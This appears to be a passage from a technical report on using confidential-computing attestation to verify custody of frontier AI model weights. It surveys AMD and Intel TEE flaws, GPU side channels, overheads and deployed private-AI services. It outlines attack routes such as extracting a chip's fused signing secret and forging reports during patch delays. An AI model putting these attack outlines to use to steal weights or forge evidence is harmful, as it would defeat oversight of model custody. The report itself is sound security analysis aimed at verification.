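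BadFuse removes that limit by recovering the fused secret itself. The hardware stops firmware from reading the secret directly, but Shen and Qin found that it didn't sufficiently restrict other access to the fuses, and they used that access to recover the secret. The secret is T₂₅₅, the top of the chain, so whoever has it can calculate the key for every version, including ones AMD hasn't released. Demanding the newest firmware therefore doesn't protect a checker, because a forger can sign with that version's key.

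AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action because BadFuse first requires MilanLaunchy, which exploits an already disclosed flaw. This answer is weak for anyone relying on attestation, because MilanLaunchy alone yields keys that a careful checker already rejects, and BadFuse turns them into keys that the checker accepts.

Milan owners also can't expect a complete repair, because the remedies Shen and Qin propose mostly change the hardware or its permanent start-up code, which would help only future chips. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips run an additional check on decrypted firmware that blocks MilanLaunchy, and Shen and Qin claim the extraction only for Milan.

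Each chip has its own secret, so extracting one doesn't expose the rest of a fleet. But the attack needs no laboratory, because the firmware can be loaded through the server's built-in remote-management controller, as Shen and Qin did, and data-centre staff use that controller routinely. A developer could attack one or all of its Milan servers and later reports would not reveal it, so a custody check should exclude Milan machines.

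### Fewer public attacks on Intel TDX

Researchers published less about software attacks on Intel's TDX in 2026, though it had serious flaws too. In February, Google and Intel released a joint review of TDX 1.5 that found five vulnerabilities, all of which Intel fixed. The worst let a hostile host switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode while moving it to another server, even after attestation. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD had disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in one round, including critical flaws in TDX software. Some fixes across the two companies' products were still pending or unavailable. The DDRop team forged TDX reports in September, but needed an interposer to do it.

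AMD has a longer list of known flaws than Intel's TDX, but some of the difference may come from AMD's openness, so it doesn't show that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test whether hostile boot firmware could misdirect traffic inside Intel's chips as well, but gave up because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD because it had published source code and documentation. Google reviewers had earlier looked for this kind of weakness in TDX and found none, but they also said the lack of specifications and source code was an obstacle.

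### What side channels have recovered from AI chips

A running model's weights sit mostly in GPU memory, which none of these CPU attacks reads directly. But the weights pass through the CPU's TEE on their way to the GPU, so an attacker who could read the TEE's memory during loading would get the weights or the data key. The published tests used ordinary virtual machines such as Linux guests, so none of them has shown this with a large model.

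Attacks on accelerators themselves have recovered much less from protected systems. Some recover only a model's architecture. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), Dutta and colleagues ran a program on one GPU of an older NVIDIA server and timed its access to another GPU's cache. They used the delays to infer how many units a small neural network had in one layer. Those GPUs had no confidential mode, and the method requires the attacker's program to run on the same server as the model, which is unlikely if a frontier developer uses the whole server for one model.

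Electromagnetic attacks need physical access because they rely on a probe placed near the chip to pick up faint radio signals from its calculations. *TPUXtract* (2024), from North Carolina State University, recovered the architecture of networks on a small Google accelerator with 99.91% accuracy, but not their weights. *BarraCUDA*, by Horvath and colleagues, recovered weights of image-recognition networks from an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small hobbyist computer. Neither device had a confidential mode like the one on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs.

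The size of frontier models is a considerable obstacle to this method. If an attacker could recover 1,000 weights a second from electromagnetic signals, a model with a trillion weights would take:

10¹² / 1,000 = 10⁹ seconds ≈ 32 years

Thousands of chips also share the work in a large data centre, so their signals overlap.

*Hermes Attack* (2021) describes the most complete theft of models from a GPU. Zhu and colleagues recorded the unencrypted traffic between a CPU and three NVIDIA graphics cards and used it to reconstruct entire models that performed as well as the originals. With confidential mode on, the same recording would contain only encrypted data.

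Encryption doesn't hide when data moves or how much. If a model is too big for GPU memory, the driver moves pages of it between the CPU and GPU as needed. The host still relays those pages in confidential mode, so it could count and time them. This might reveal the order in which the model uses its layers, or how busy it is, which is much less than the weights themselves.

Studies of CPU TEEs show that such patterns can sometimes reveal more. Schlüter and colleagues mention two earlier attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that tracked changes in encrypted memory while neural networks ran and recovered weights and users' inputs. Two others, Heracles and Relocate+Vote, made AMD's security processor move encrypted pages to new addresses, which bypassed part of the encryption's protection. All four attacks targeted CPU memory with CPU protection on, and none took weights from a GPU in confidential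 mode. AMD's option for hiding encrypted memory is meant to stop such attacks.

Some of a commercial model's weights have leaked without a hardware attack. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a mathematical symmetry, by sending less than $20 worth of ordinary queries. A TEE can't prevent this because the model's answers contain the information. OpenAI changed its service to make the attack harder.

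No published experiment has recovered the full weights of a frontier model from a GPU in confidential mode. This is moderately reassuring, but few outsiders have had both the equipment and the documentation to try. A checker also can't assume that vendors will fix every leak. In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, AMD responded to one set of reported leaks by placing them all outside SEV-SNP's threat model. In these leaks, the hypervisor uses features for sharing cache and memory bandwidth.

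### How long a repair takes

AMD's reports show the versions of the security firmware and microcode, so a checker can set a minimum version and reject reports from anything older. This works against attacks like Fabricked and Mior, in which the attacker falsifies the measurement but doesn't have the signing key. A machine running flawed firmware has to sign with the key for that version. However, the defence works only if the fix raises a version number, because otherwise reports from repaired and unrepaired machines look the same.

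Getting a fix onto servers takes months. Researchers reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and the attack became public in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. For Mior, AMD's schedule left about four months between the first firmware and the platform firmware. AMD gives the platform firmware to server makers, who have to turn it into updates for their own machines before customers can get it. Mior became public in November, before AMD planned to deliver the last part of the fix.

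The operator then has to install the update. Some security firmware can load while a server is running, but a boot firmware update takes effect only after a restart. If the operator of the 10,000-server fleet described earlier restarted 200 servers a day, the update would take 50 days. A checker who raised the minimum version on the day of release would have to reject reports from nearly the whole fleet, while waiting for the last server would mean accepting doubtful reports for weeks. A reasonable compromise is to set a deadline for each part of the fleet and rely on guards, seals or resident inspectors until then.

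### Reports signed before a flaw became public

A custody claim also depends on old reports, and a new flaw can undermine reports that the checker accepted years ago. Their status depends on what the flaw allows:

| What the flaw allows | Example | What an old report still shows | What the checker should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading protected memory | Skyfall | Which software started, but not that its secrets stayed inside | Ask for a new data key and look for other evidence about the period |
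| Falsifying the measurement | Fabricked, Mior | That a genuine chip signed it, but not which software ran | Treat the period as unverified if the developer controlled the host |
| Extracting the fused secret | BadFuse | Very little, since the forger needs no machine to sign | Reject the chip generation |

A new data key helps only if the thief took the old one but hadn't yet copied the encrypted weights.

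A flaw casts doubt on reports made since it first existed, which can be long before it was published. A transparency log can prove that a report is from March, but if the firmware already had the flaw in March, the developer could have exploited it then. Reports from before publication keep some value, because fewer people knew of the flaw then and the developer might not have been among them.

Disclosure of a flaw can greatly weaken an attestation report as evidence. Suppose the checker puts the chance that a declared machine runs unapproved software at 10% before seeing any report. If a dishonest host could produce a valid report only 1% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a valid report lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If the checker later learns of a flaw and decides that a dishonest host could have produced a valid report half the time, the same report lowers the chance only to about 5%.

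Checkers should therefore keep every original report, with its version numbers and chip identifier, rather than just a note that the machine passed. When a vendor announces a flaw, they can find the affected reports and reassess the periods those reports cover. New reports from repaired firmware are good evidence about the present, but they can't show what happened while the flaw was open. If a developer controlled its own hosts during that time, only other evidence, such as camera footage, network limits or a cloud company's records, can support the claim for that period.

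### An unsound root of trust, or ordinary repair

These attacks could mean that AMD's root of trust is unsound. Fabricked, BREAKFAST, Staleus and Mior all exploit how the security processor communicates with the rest of the chip. The earlier *RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupted the same ownership table with a single eight-byte overwrite. The fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior. Giersfeld and colleagues call the problem systemic and expect piecemeal fixes to be only a stopgap. BadFuse is more serious because it defeats the mechanism meant to make fixes effective.

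The same events are also consistent with a repair process that mostly works. Academics found the flaws and told AMD, which issued updates for most of them. Versioned keys let customers reject unrepaired machines, and the newer chips already block MilanLaunchy. Much of the series came from overlapping groups at ETH Zurich that repeatedly studied one part of the chip, so the series may reflect a newly examined weak point rather than equally bad security everywhere.

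BadFuse supports the pessimistic reading for Milan. The evidence for Zen 4 and Zen 5 is still consistent with either that reading or the repair reading. If someone extracted the fused secret from those chips using software alone, ordinary patching could no longer restore trust in them. The repair reading would be much stronger if AMD adopted the broader changes to its internal network and skilled teams then failed for several years to misdirect the security processor. If new attacks kept appearing despite those changes, that would count against it.

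The overlap between independent discoveries would also be informative. If two teams search the same firmware separately, a standard method for estimating animal populations gives a rough total:

total flaws ≈ (flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B) / flaws found by both

If each team finds ten flaws and five are the same, the estimate is 20 flaws in total, of which the teams have found 15. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100, and 81 remain to be found. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, so it tends to miss the hardest ones, and the estimate is closer to a minimum. AMD or a group of regulators could pay for such a search and publish the size of the overlap without revealing the flaws.

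Even a good repair process helps a cloud customer more than it helps an outside checker. The customer wants to know that its data is safe on today's firmware, and a hostile cloud administrator has to find a flaw before AMD repairs it on that customer's machines. But a developer that wants a secret copy of its own weights can wait for any flaw on any of its machines, then delay the update for a few days and call the delay routine maintenance. The checker could limit this opportunity by requiring vendors to warn it confidentially as soon as they learn of a serious flaw, so that it can increase physical monitoring before the details become public.

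## Measured cost and hardware support at frontier scale

A checker can demand attestation only from accelerators (the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic) that support it, and a developer is more likely to agree if those chips stay fast with protection turned on. Both support and speed depend on which accelerators the developer has bought.

### Which accelerators can run inside a TEE

NVIDIA appears to be the only company whose accelerators have a full confidential mode of their own. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this mode for the Hopper generation and its successor, Blackwell. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* (2026) covers the announcement of the next generation, Vera Rubin. For other makers' chips, the main public sources are a comparison by elsiejang1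 (early 2026) and a technical brief by Google (November 2025).

| Accelerator | Protection | Status | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200) | One GPU, or eight with unencrypted links between them | Available | Nertney and Mandakolathur, August 2025 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200, B300, RTX PRO 6000) | Up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with encrypted links; the RTX PRO 6000 has no NVLink | Available | Nertney and Mandakolathur, August 2025 |
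| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs with encrypted links | Announced, with deliveries due in the second half of 2026 | CRN Asia, January 2026 |
| AMD Instinct | An encrypted link to a confidential virtual machine, but no TEE in the GPU | Depends on support in the CPU | elsiejang1, early 2026 |
| Google TPU | A hardened platform for Google's own AI service | No confidential mode for customers | elsiejang1, early 2026; Google, November 2025 |
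| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Attestation of the surrounding server software | No confidential mode in the chip | elsiejang1, early 2026 |

Customers can already rent the first two. In July 2026 Google made Hopper GPUs generally available in Confidential Space, its service for attested programs, according to *google cloud expands confidential computing for ai workloads* (2026). thenote.app's *Verifiable, private AI* reported that Google also offers confidential virtual machines with the RTX PRO 6000 worldwide, with AMD SEV as the CPU protection. A checker should ask whether "AMD SEV" here means the older SEV or SEV-SNP, which Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend because it also guards against tampering with memory.

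A vendor-supported configuration may still be unsuitable for a custody check. NVIDIA lists AMD's Milan processors as suitable for Hopper's eight-GPU mode, although Shen and Qin extracted that generation's root secret. NVIDIA also removed encryption between the GPUs in this mode to make it faster, which is a further weakness when the developer hosts its own machines.

Blackwell encrypts those links, but its attestation evidence has a different gap. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested a B300 server in which several confidential virtual machines can share the switches that connect the GPUs. Software on the host programs the switches, and the attestation evidence doesn't cover that software or the routes it sets. Encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable, but the checker has no signed evidence of where the data can go.

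NVIDIA's Vera Rubin would extend confidential computing to a whole rack. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to cover the CPUs, the GPUs and the links between them at that scale. In July 2026 NVIDIA said the system was moving into full production, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* gave an autumn launch date. The confidential mode may take longer to reach customers than the chip. NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024 but did not add it to its confidential computing white paper until August 2025. A checker should therefore treat rack-scale encryption as an announced feature until customers can get attestation reports from these racks and outsiders have tested them.

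Google's two statements about confidential computing on its TPUs are compatible because they describe different things. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative told elsiejang1 that the chips had no confidential computing support. The representative was talking about a chip feature that Google's cloud customers could use themselves if it existed. A month later, Google's brief said that its TPU platform, from the sixth generation on, had properties "comparable to a typical TEE". The brief describes Google's own Private AI Compute service, in which the machines run only attested workloads and administrators can't get into them.

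elsiejang1 bases the comparison partly on whether a chip encrypts its memory. That test is too simple, because according to Yin and Wang NVIDIA's GPUs don't encrypt their own memory either. They block outside access to it. For a custody check, it matters more whether the chip isolates its memory from the host and signs a report about its own state.

### Where the cost comes from

Confidential mode barely slows the calculations inside a GPU. Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential computing company Phala, found that a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays arise when data or commands move between chips.

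The CPU sends encrypted data to the GPU through a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. On the B300, this cut the transfer speed from 55 gigabytes a second to 11. The lower speed matters little once the weights are in GPU memory, because they stay there.

Small, frequent commands are a bigger problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from the company Confidential AI, found that submitting one piece of work to a B200 took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. One common serving program submitted about 185 pieces of work for each round of tokens:

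185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

A round normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so output fell by a third. Engineers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the whole sequence of commands and submitting it all at once. In a simplified test, that reduced the extra time per round from 141% to 4%.

Serving software also saves time by copying finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next round. In confidential mode the program has to wait for the copy, which cut the output of a small model, Qwen3-8B, by 34% to 39%. Confidential AI moved the waiting to a separate worker, and a larger model on one GPU then lost less than 1% of its output in most tests. Much of the overhead in older reports may therefore come from software that was not adapted to confidential mode.

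Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. On four B200s, it reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18% and increased the time for a short message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Attestation itself takes little time. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes it as typically a one-time event at start-up that doesn't delay individual requests. A custody check needs repeated challenges, but signing a report every few minutes would take a negligible share of a server's time. Loading the weights can take much longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model with the standard loader, and 8.4 seconds after they opened several encrypted channels in advance. If eight GPUs loaded equal parts of a one-terabyte model at those rates, loading would take about nine minutes with the standard loader and 17 seconds with the channels already open. The difference matters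 when a security update forces a whole fleet to restart.

Engineers also lose some tools in confidential mode. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters because they could reveal what a program is doing, and it restricts precise timers for a similar reason. Software that uses those timers to choose the fastest way to do a calculation can end up choosing a slower one. A separate development mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. Developers can use it to improve their software, but a checker shouldn't accept it on machines that hold the real weights.

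Newer equipment could remove the bounce buffer. The TDISP standard lets a confidential virtual machine exchange data with a GPU directly over an encrypted connection, but the CPU, GPU, firmware and drivers must all support it. Confidential AI reported in June 2026 that this support was not yet shipping for the system it tested.

### Serving a model on several GPUs

Studies of single Hopper GPUs from 2024 onwards found that language-model calculations ran within a few percent of normal speed. Frontier models need several GPUs, so the 2026 results for Blackwell are more relevant.

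| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights; 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out; 32 requests at once | About 3% |
| Same | Four B200s | Same | 1.5% |
| Same | Eight B200s | Same, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights; 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out; 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% |
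| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights; default settings | 13% to 26% |

Encryption slows short answers proportionally more because it delays data exchange between GPUs, which is heavy while they process the prompt. Generating each further token requires much less traffic, so a long answer spreads the initial delay over more output. A service whose models write long answers should therefore slow down less than one that processes long documents and replies in a sentence.

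The one-GPU result is worse than the eight-GPU results because Yin and Wang used unmodified software. They changed one scheduling setting and recovered 57% of the loss.

All three benchmarks come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but its table includes losses of up to 7.5%. Yin and Wang had the B300 only for a limited time and ran most tests once. I still expect a well-configured service to lose less than 10% on most workloads, because two separate teams measured single-digit losses on large models and agree on the causes.

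That estimate may not hold for faster chips. With the same software and workload, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. The B300 finished its calculations sooner, but its encrypted connection to the CPU was no faster. VentureBeat lists Vera Rubin's GPUs as 2.5 times as fast as Blackwell's for inference, so the percentage loss could grow again unless the connection also gets faster.

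### Training across GPUs

Training requires more communication than serving. In the common method called data parallelism, each GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then combine their gradients, the corrections to the weights that those examples suggest. They pass the gradients around a ring in portions, and encrypt and decrypt at every step. With n GPUs and k rounds of exchange, each GPU performs:

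encryptions and decryptions = 4 × k × (n − 1)

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, counted 142 rounds per training step for GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model, or 1,704 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2-XL trained 41.6 times slower with encryption than without it, and the average slowdown across six models was 8.68 times. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger portions reduced GPT-2-XL's slowdown to about three times.

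Lee and colleagues had to emulate the protection, because NVIDIA hadn't released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs. They wrote their own encryption programs, which competed with the training for the GPUs' time. Blackwell has encryption built into the links, and Confidential AI measured far lower costs on eight B200s:

| Model | Time without protection | Time with protection | Increase |
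|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| Same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| Mixture of specialised parts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

The two sets of results show that the 2025 slowdowns are a poor guide to current hardware. They don't measure progress on a single test, though, because the models and the methods of dividing the work also differ.

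Neither team measured training across several real confidential servers, which is how developers train frontier models. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through their network cards without involving the CPU. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. If each GPU had to send ten gigabytes to another server at every training step, a network card that carries 50 gigabytes a second would take 0.2 seconds, but a bounce buffer limited to ten gigabytes a second would take one second. The GPUs might do other work during some of that delay, but the 10% to 13% measured inside one server probably underestimates the overhead of a large training run.

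### What the overhead means for a fleet

The fleet in the earlier example had 10,000 servers with eight GPUs each, or 80,000 GPUs. If confidential mode reduces each GPU's output, the developer needs more of them to serve the same customers:

GPUs needed = 80,000 / (1 − loss of output)

The training figures measure extra time instead, so the developer would multiply 80,000 by 1.13 for a 13% increase.

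| Measured case | Overhead | GPUs needed | Extra GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, well configured | 3% less output | 82,474 | 2,474 |
| Serving with short answers | 14.4% less output | 93,458 | 13,458 |
| Serving with unadapted software | 38.9% less output | 130,933 | 50,933 |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 13% more time | 90,400 | 10,400 |

These figures assume that overhead measured on one server or one GPU applies to the whole fleet, and that adding GPUs increases output proportionally. Confidential mode doesn't raise each GPU's power use, so only the extra machines would increase electricity use. At 1,100 watts each, the power limit in NVIDIA's test, the 2,474 GPUs in the first row would draw about 2.7 megawatts. That expense is real but isn't a strong reason for a frontier developer to refuse attestation. With unadapted software, the extra GPUs would draw 56 megawatts.

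### Which stages attested hardware can cover

Developers can now serve large models in attested hardware. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of usable memory, enough for the one-terabyte model in the earlier example and its working data. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* lists support for frontier models in the company's validated design. Very large services sometimes process prompts on one group of servers and generate the answers on another. This setup is harder to protect because the traffic between servers has to go through the CPUs, which is slower.

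Fine-tuning, compression and evaluation are also feasible when the job fits on one server, although losing diagnostic tools will slow some of the work. The largest model in the training benchmark had only about 43 billion weights, so the overhead for a frontier model is uncertain.

Using confidential computing for a full frontier training run requires new hardware. Vera Rubin would enlarge the protected group from eight GPUs to 72, but 80,000 GPUs would still fill 1,112 racks, and data would have to move between all of them. Network cards that can exchange data directly with confidential GPUs would help more. Until developers can use these cards at scale, attestation can cover a model's weights mainly after training.

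### Fleets with several kinds of chip

Using chips from several companies limits coverage more than the overhead does. Anthropic already uses chips from three companies, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced deals for AMD chips and custom Broadcom chips to supplement its NVIDIA fleet. elsiejang1 points out that a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

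Suppose 60% of an 80,000-chip fleet supports attestation and the developer runs the same model on all of it. The checker can get reports from 48,000 chips, but the other 32,000 can hold the same weights in readable form.

The developer could restrict its most sensitive model to the 48,000 supported chips and use the rest for less dangerous models. If all the chips were equally fast, that model would lose access to 40% of the fleet's capacity, compared with a loss of about 3% from encryption. The checker would also need evidence that the developer never moves the model to the other chips when demand is high. An inventory should therefore list which models each group of chips may run, as well as how many chips support attestation.

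Large customers may be able to change what chip makers offer. The Google representative told elsiejang1 that more demand might lead the company to plan confidential TPUs, and NVIDIA began researching confidential GPUs because one customer asked for them. But that research started around 2019, and the first confidential GPUs shipped in July 2023. If other makers took as long, a developer that asked for confidential chips today would still be running some models on unsupported chips in 2030.

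## What deployed systems let outsiders check

Companies run AI models on attested hardware for the public and for business customers. Most of these services aim to keep users' prompts private, and a few protect a model's weights from whoever hosts them. The attestation evidence therefore goes to users or to the model's owner, and an outside checker has to rely on what the companies publish for them.

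### Services that protect prompts

Apple, Meta and Google each handle some AI requests on servers that, they say, their own staff can't see into. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute that November. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that on September 16, 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere added an encrypted version of Model Vault, which runs its models on machines dedicated to a single business customer.

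*OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on building such a service from hardware that anyone can buy, graded several designs on the public evidence for seven properties, including encryption all the way to the machine that runs the model, deletion of the prompt afterwards, reproducible builds, and a root of trust that doesn't belong to the service's operator. None of the seven concerns where the weights are, because a user only needs to know about the machine that receives the prompt.

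| Service | What the company publishes | Outside review | Who vouches for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Software images in a public log, some source code, a research environment | Open to any researcher | Apple |
| Meta Private Processing | A technical description and audit reports | Two detailed audits | AMD and NVIDIA |
| Google Private AI Compute | A technical brief and an audit summary | One audit by NCC Group | AMD for the CPU, Google for the TPU |
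| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Security documentation; Cohere says much of the software is open source | None named in its security documentation | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA |

Apple's system lets outsiders check the most. A researcher who suspects that Apple's servers save prompts to disk can download the software image from the log, run it in the research environment and look for code that does this. The result applies to the live service because users' devices send prompts only to servers running logged software.

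*OpenPcc* points out, however, that nobody outside Apple can rebuild the images, because much of the source code and build process is private. Researchers therefore have to study compiled software, where back doors are harder to find. Apple also designs the chips and runs the authority that certifies them, so users have to trust Apple that a machine is running the logged software.

Apple's hardware checks may be a more useful model for custody checks. During manufacture, Apple takes X-ray and optical images of the circuit boards and compares them with reference images. It later repeats the process on a sample of installed servers. Apple says an outside observer also monitors the checks on new servers. The images might reveal an altered board, which an attestation report can't. A custody check could use the same method if the checker's own inspectors took the images.

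When Meta let Trail of Bits audit its system, the reviewers found that its attestation reports contained no fresh challenge, so an attacker who extracted a connection key from one machine could have reused the old report indefinitely to intercept traffic inside Meta's network. Meta has fixed this. Trail of Bits also found that a malicious server could give each user a different encryption key to identify who sent a request. Apple prevents this by publishing its keys in the log.

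In its audit, Trail of Bits rated Meta's lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem, because changing a single instruction in one program might be enough to add a back door. By December 2025 Meta had made some progress, but outsiders still couldn't fully reproduce its builds. Trail of Bits missed the relay attack on attested TLS.

Google publishes less. According to *OpenPcc*, outsiders can inspect neither the source code nor the software images of Private AI Compute. Google did release a summary of a review by NCC Group, a British security firm, which concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk to users' data, except where Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it. Most users can probably accept that exception, but it is the main concern for a custody check, because the checker wants to know what the developer's management could do.

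*OpenPcc* is inconsistent about who vouches for Google's hardware. Its text likens Google to Apple because Google controls both the TPU and its certificates, but its table gives Google full marks for an independent root of trust. Both are partly right, since AMD signs for the CPU and Google signs for the TPU. The text is the better guide for weights because the TPU holds them while the model runs.

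Google Cloud separately offers its customers tools that set up an attested connection before an app sends a prompt. The tools let customers check a server running software they chose, but provide no evidence about Google's own weights.

### How much of Cohere's service can be checked

Cohere both develops and operates Model Vault Encrypted, so its service comes closer to the situation in a custody check. Cohere says the containers inside the confidential virtual machine are open source, and that a reproducible process builds the machine's image and registers its measurements. If this covers all the software that handles weights, outsiders could learn more about Cohere's serving software than about Apple's, Meta's or Google's.

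Kerner reported at the launch, though, that Cohere still planned to open-source the full serving stack so that auditors could confirm it doesn't log or export data. The two statements may refer to different parts of the software. A checker should ask specifically about the inference server, because it has access to the prompts and the weights.

It is also unclear how often customers get fresh evidence. Manoj Govindassamy, who directs Cohere's serving work, told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report. Kerner couldn't establish whether verification happens on each request or only when the machine starts. If it happens only at startup, customers could be relying on a weeks-old report.

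Cohere lists side channels, attacks that need deep physical access, and the timing and size of messages as remaining risks. It charges the same for the encrypted and standard versions, which is consistent with the low overheads that NVIDIA and others measured on recent GPUs.

*OpenPcc* also describes a working prototype whose software outsiders can rebuild. It runs on an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100, and the extra steps for each request added less than 10% to the GPU's calculation time, beyond the overhead of the protected hardware itself. The prototype shows that a fully open service is technically possible, but it serves the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which the public can already download. A frontier developer would have to decide whether to reveal inference code that gives it a commercial advantage.

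### NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro System

An attestation report is poor evidence for promises about what a company's staff can do. Amazon says that no employee can log in to the servers that run its cloud or read the memory of a customer's programs. The servers use the Nitro System, Amazon's own combination of chips and software. A Nitro attestation report, which Amazon itself signs, can identify the program a customer started, but it doesn't show that Amazon has no hidden administrative command that would let staff in.

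Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders find such restrictions hard to verify, and they point to a third-party review of Nitro that NCC Group published in 2023. The review compared Nitro's design with Amazon's claims. It found no gaps in the design that would undermine those claims, and no sign that Amazon's staff could get into any of the servers. Amazon also promises in its service terms that its staff have no such access, which gives customers a contract to enforce.

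The review adds information that a measurement can't provide, because people with inside access looked for administrative back doors and reported finding none. But Amazon hired the reviewers, and they examined a design, so their conclusion may not apply to every machine Amazon has built since. The claims also concerned access by employees through the system's normal controls, not by a team with tools and permission to open a server.

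Attestation could help a review like this stay valid for longer if the reviewers tied their findings to firmware hashes, as the Open Compute Project's scheme does. But the hashes would add little to Amazon's word unless Nitro's critical firmware were measured by something that Amazon couldn't quietly change.

A review of weight custody would need to cover the developer's own staff. Reviewers could try to establish whether any administrator can export weights, single-handedly change the key broker's rules, or restore an old backup to an ordinary server. Trail of Bits and NCC Group already do similar work on systems that protect users' data, so firms with the necessary skills exist.

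### Models that run on customers' premises

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture uses attested key release to protect weights from the organisation that hosts them. NVIDIA presents it as a third option for companies that now choose between sending data to a developer's online service and running a model whose weights are public.

NVIDIA says both sides can verify that the model runs in an approved environment, but each side sees only part of the system. The roles that NVIDIA assigns imply this division:

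| Party | What it can check | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Whether the customer's machine meets the conditions for the key | The customer's stored data and operating logs |
| Customer | Whether approved software is running in a protected environment | Plaintext weights, keys and the model's internals |
| Key-release authority | The evidence behind each request, and its own record of releases | The inside of the customer's machine, by default |
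| Regulator or other outside checker | Only what another party shares, since the design gives it no role | Everything else |

The key-release authority's records would be the most useful to a checker. If a developer says that 12 customers host its model, the records should show releases to machines at 12 sites, and the checker could ask each customer to confirm how many machines it has. A release to a machine that no customer recognises would need an explanation. Customers are useful witnesses because they run their own buildings and have little reason to hide copies for the developer.

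Those records would cover only machines that requested a key. The developer encrypted the weights, so it may still have the unencrypted originals. The customer can't check whether it does, and has no commercial reason to care.

The architecture is a published design with example components from the software companies Canonical and Fortanix. It includes no example of a developer selling a frontier model this way, but Google offers something close to it with Gemini. In April 2025, Google and NVIDIA announced that customers could run Gemini in their own data centres on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. A version for sites with no outside connection became generally available that August.

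Custody is harder to check at a disconnected site. The machine can't get its key from a broker elsewhere, so either the broker or a key delivered in advance has to be on site. Google also couldn't withdraw permission remotely or collect fresh attestation reports over the network. An inspector would probably have to visit the site and bring back the evidence.

### What developers disclose about their own weights

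Anthropic has published a series of documents that show how far it has gone with confidential computing for its own models:

| Anthropic's disclosure | Status | Relevance to a custody claim |
|---|---|---|
| Controls for AI Safety Level 3, May 2025 | Deployed | Makes theft harder |
| Design paper with Pattern Labs, June 2025 | Research | Describes how to protect weights while a model is serving |
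| Study of confidential computing throughout model development, February 2026 | Candidate project that Anthropic did not select that spring | Would have examined the training gap |
| Inference verification, October 2026 | Prototype on live traffic | Ties answers to particular weights |
| Isolated systems for serving models, October 2026 | Planned | Would limit the ways weights can leave |

None of these documents gives outsiders an attestation report.

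AI Safety Level 3 is a set of protections that Anthropic first applied to its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as part of more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold weights. Companies that host its models must have equivalent controls, including audit logs and protection against insider threats.

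The report's security section doesn't mention hardware attestation. Anthropic does cite outside audits and certificates for recognised security standards, which show that independent auditors have examined parts of its security programme. But a certificate doesn't show whether a particular server holds plaintext weights.

The design paper covers only running a finished model, not training or backups. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) describes the paper as the product of a research collaboration. *OpenPcc* grades the paper alongside Apple's and Google's live services, so readers could think Anthropic had deployed the design.

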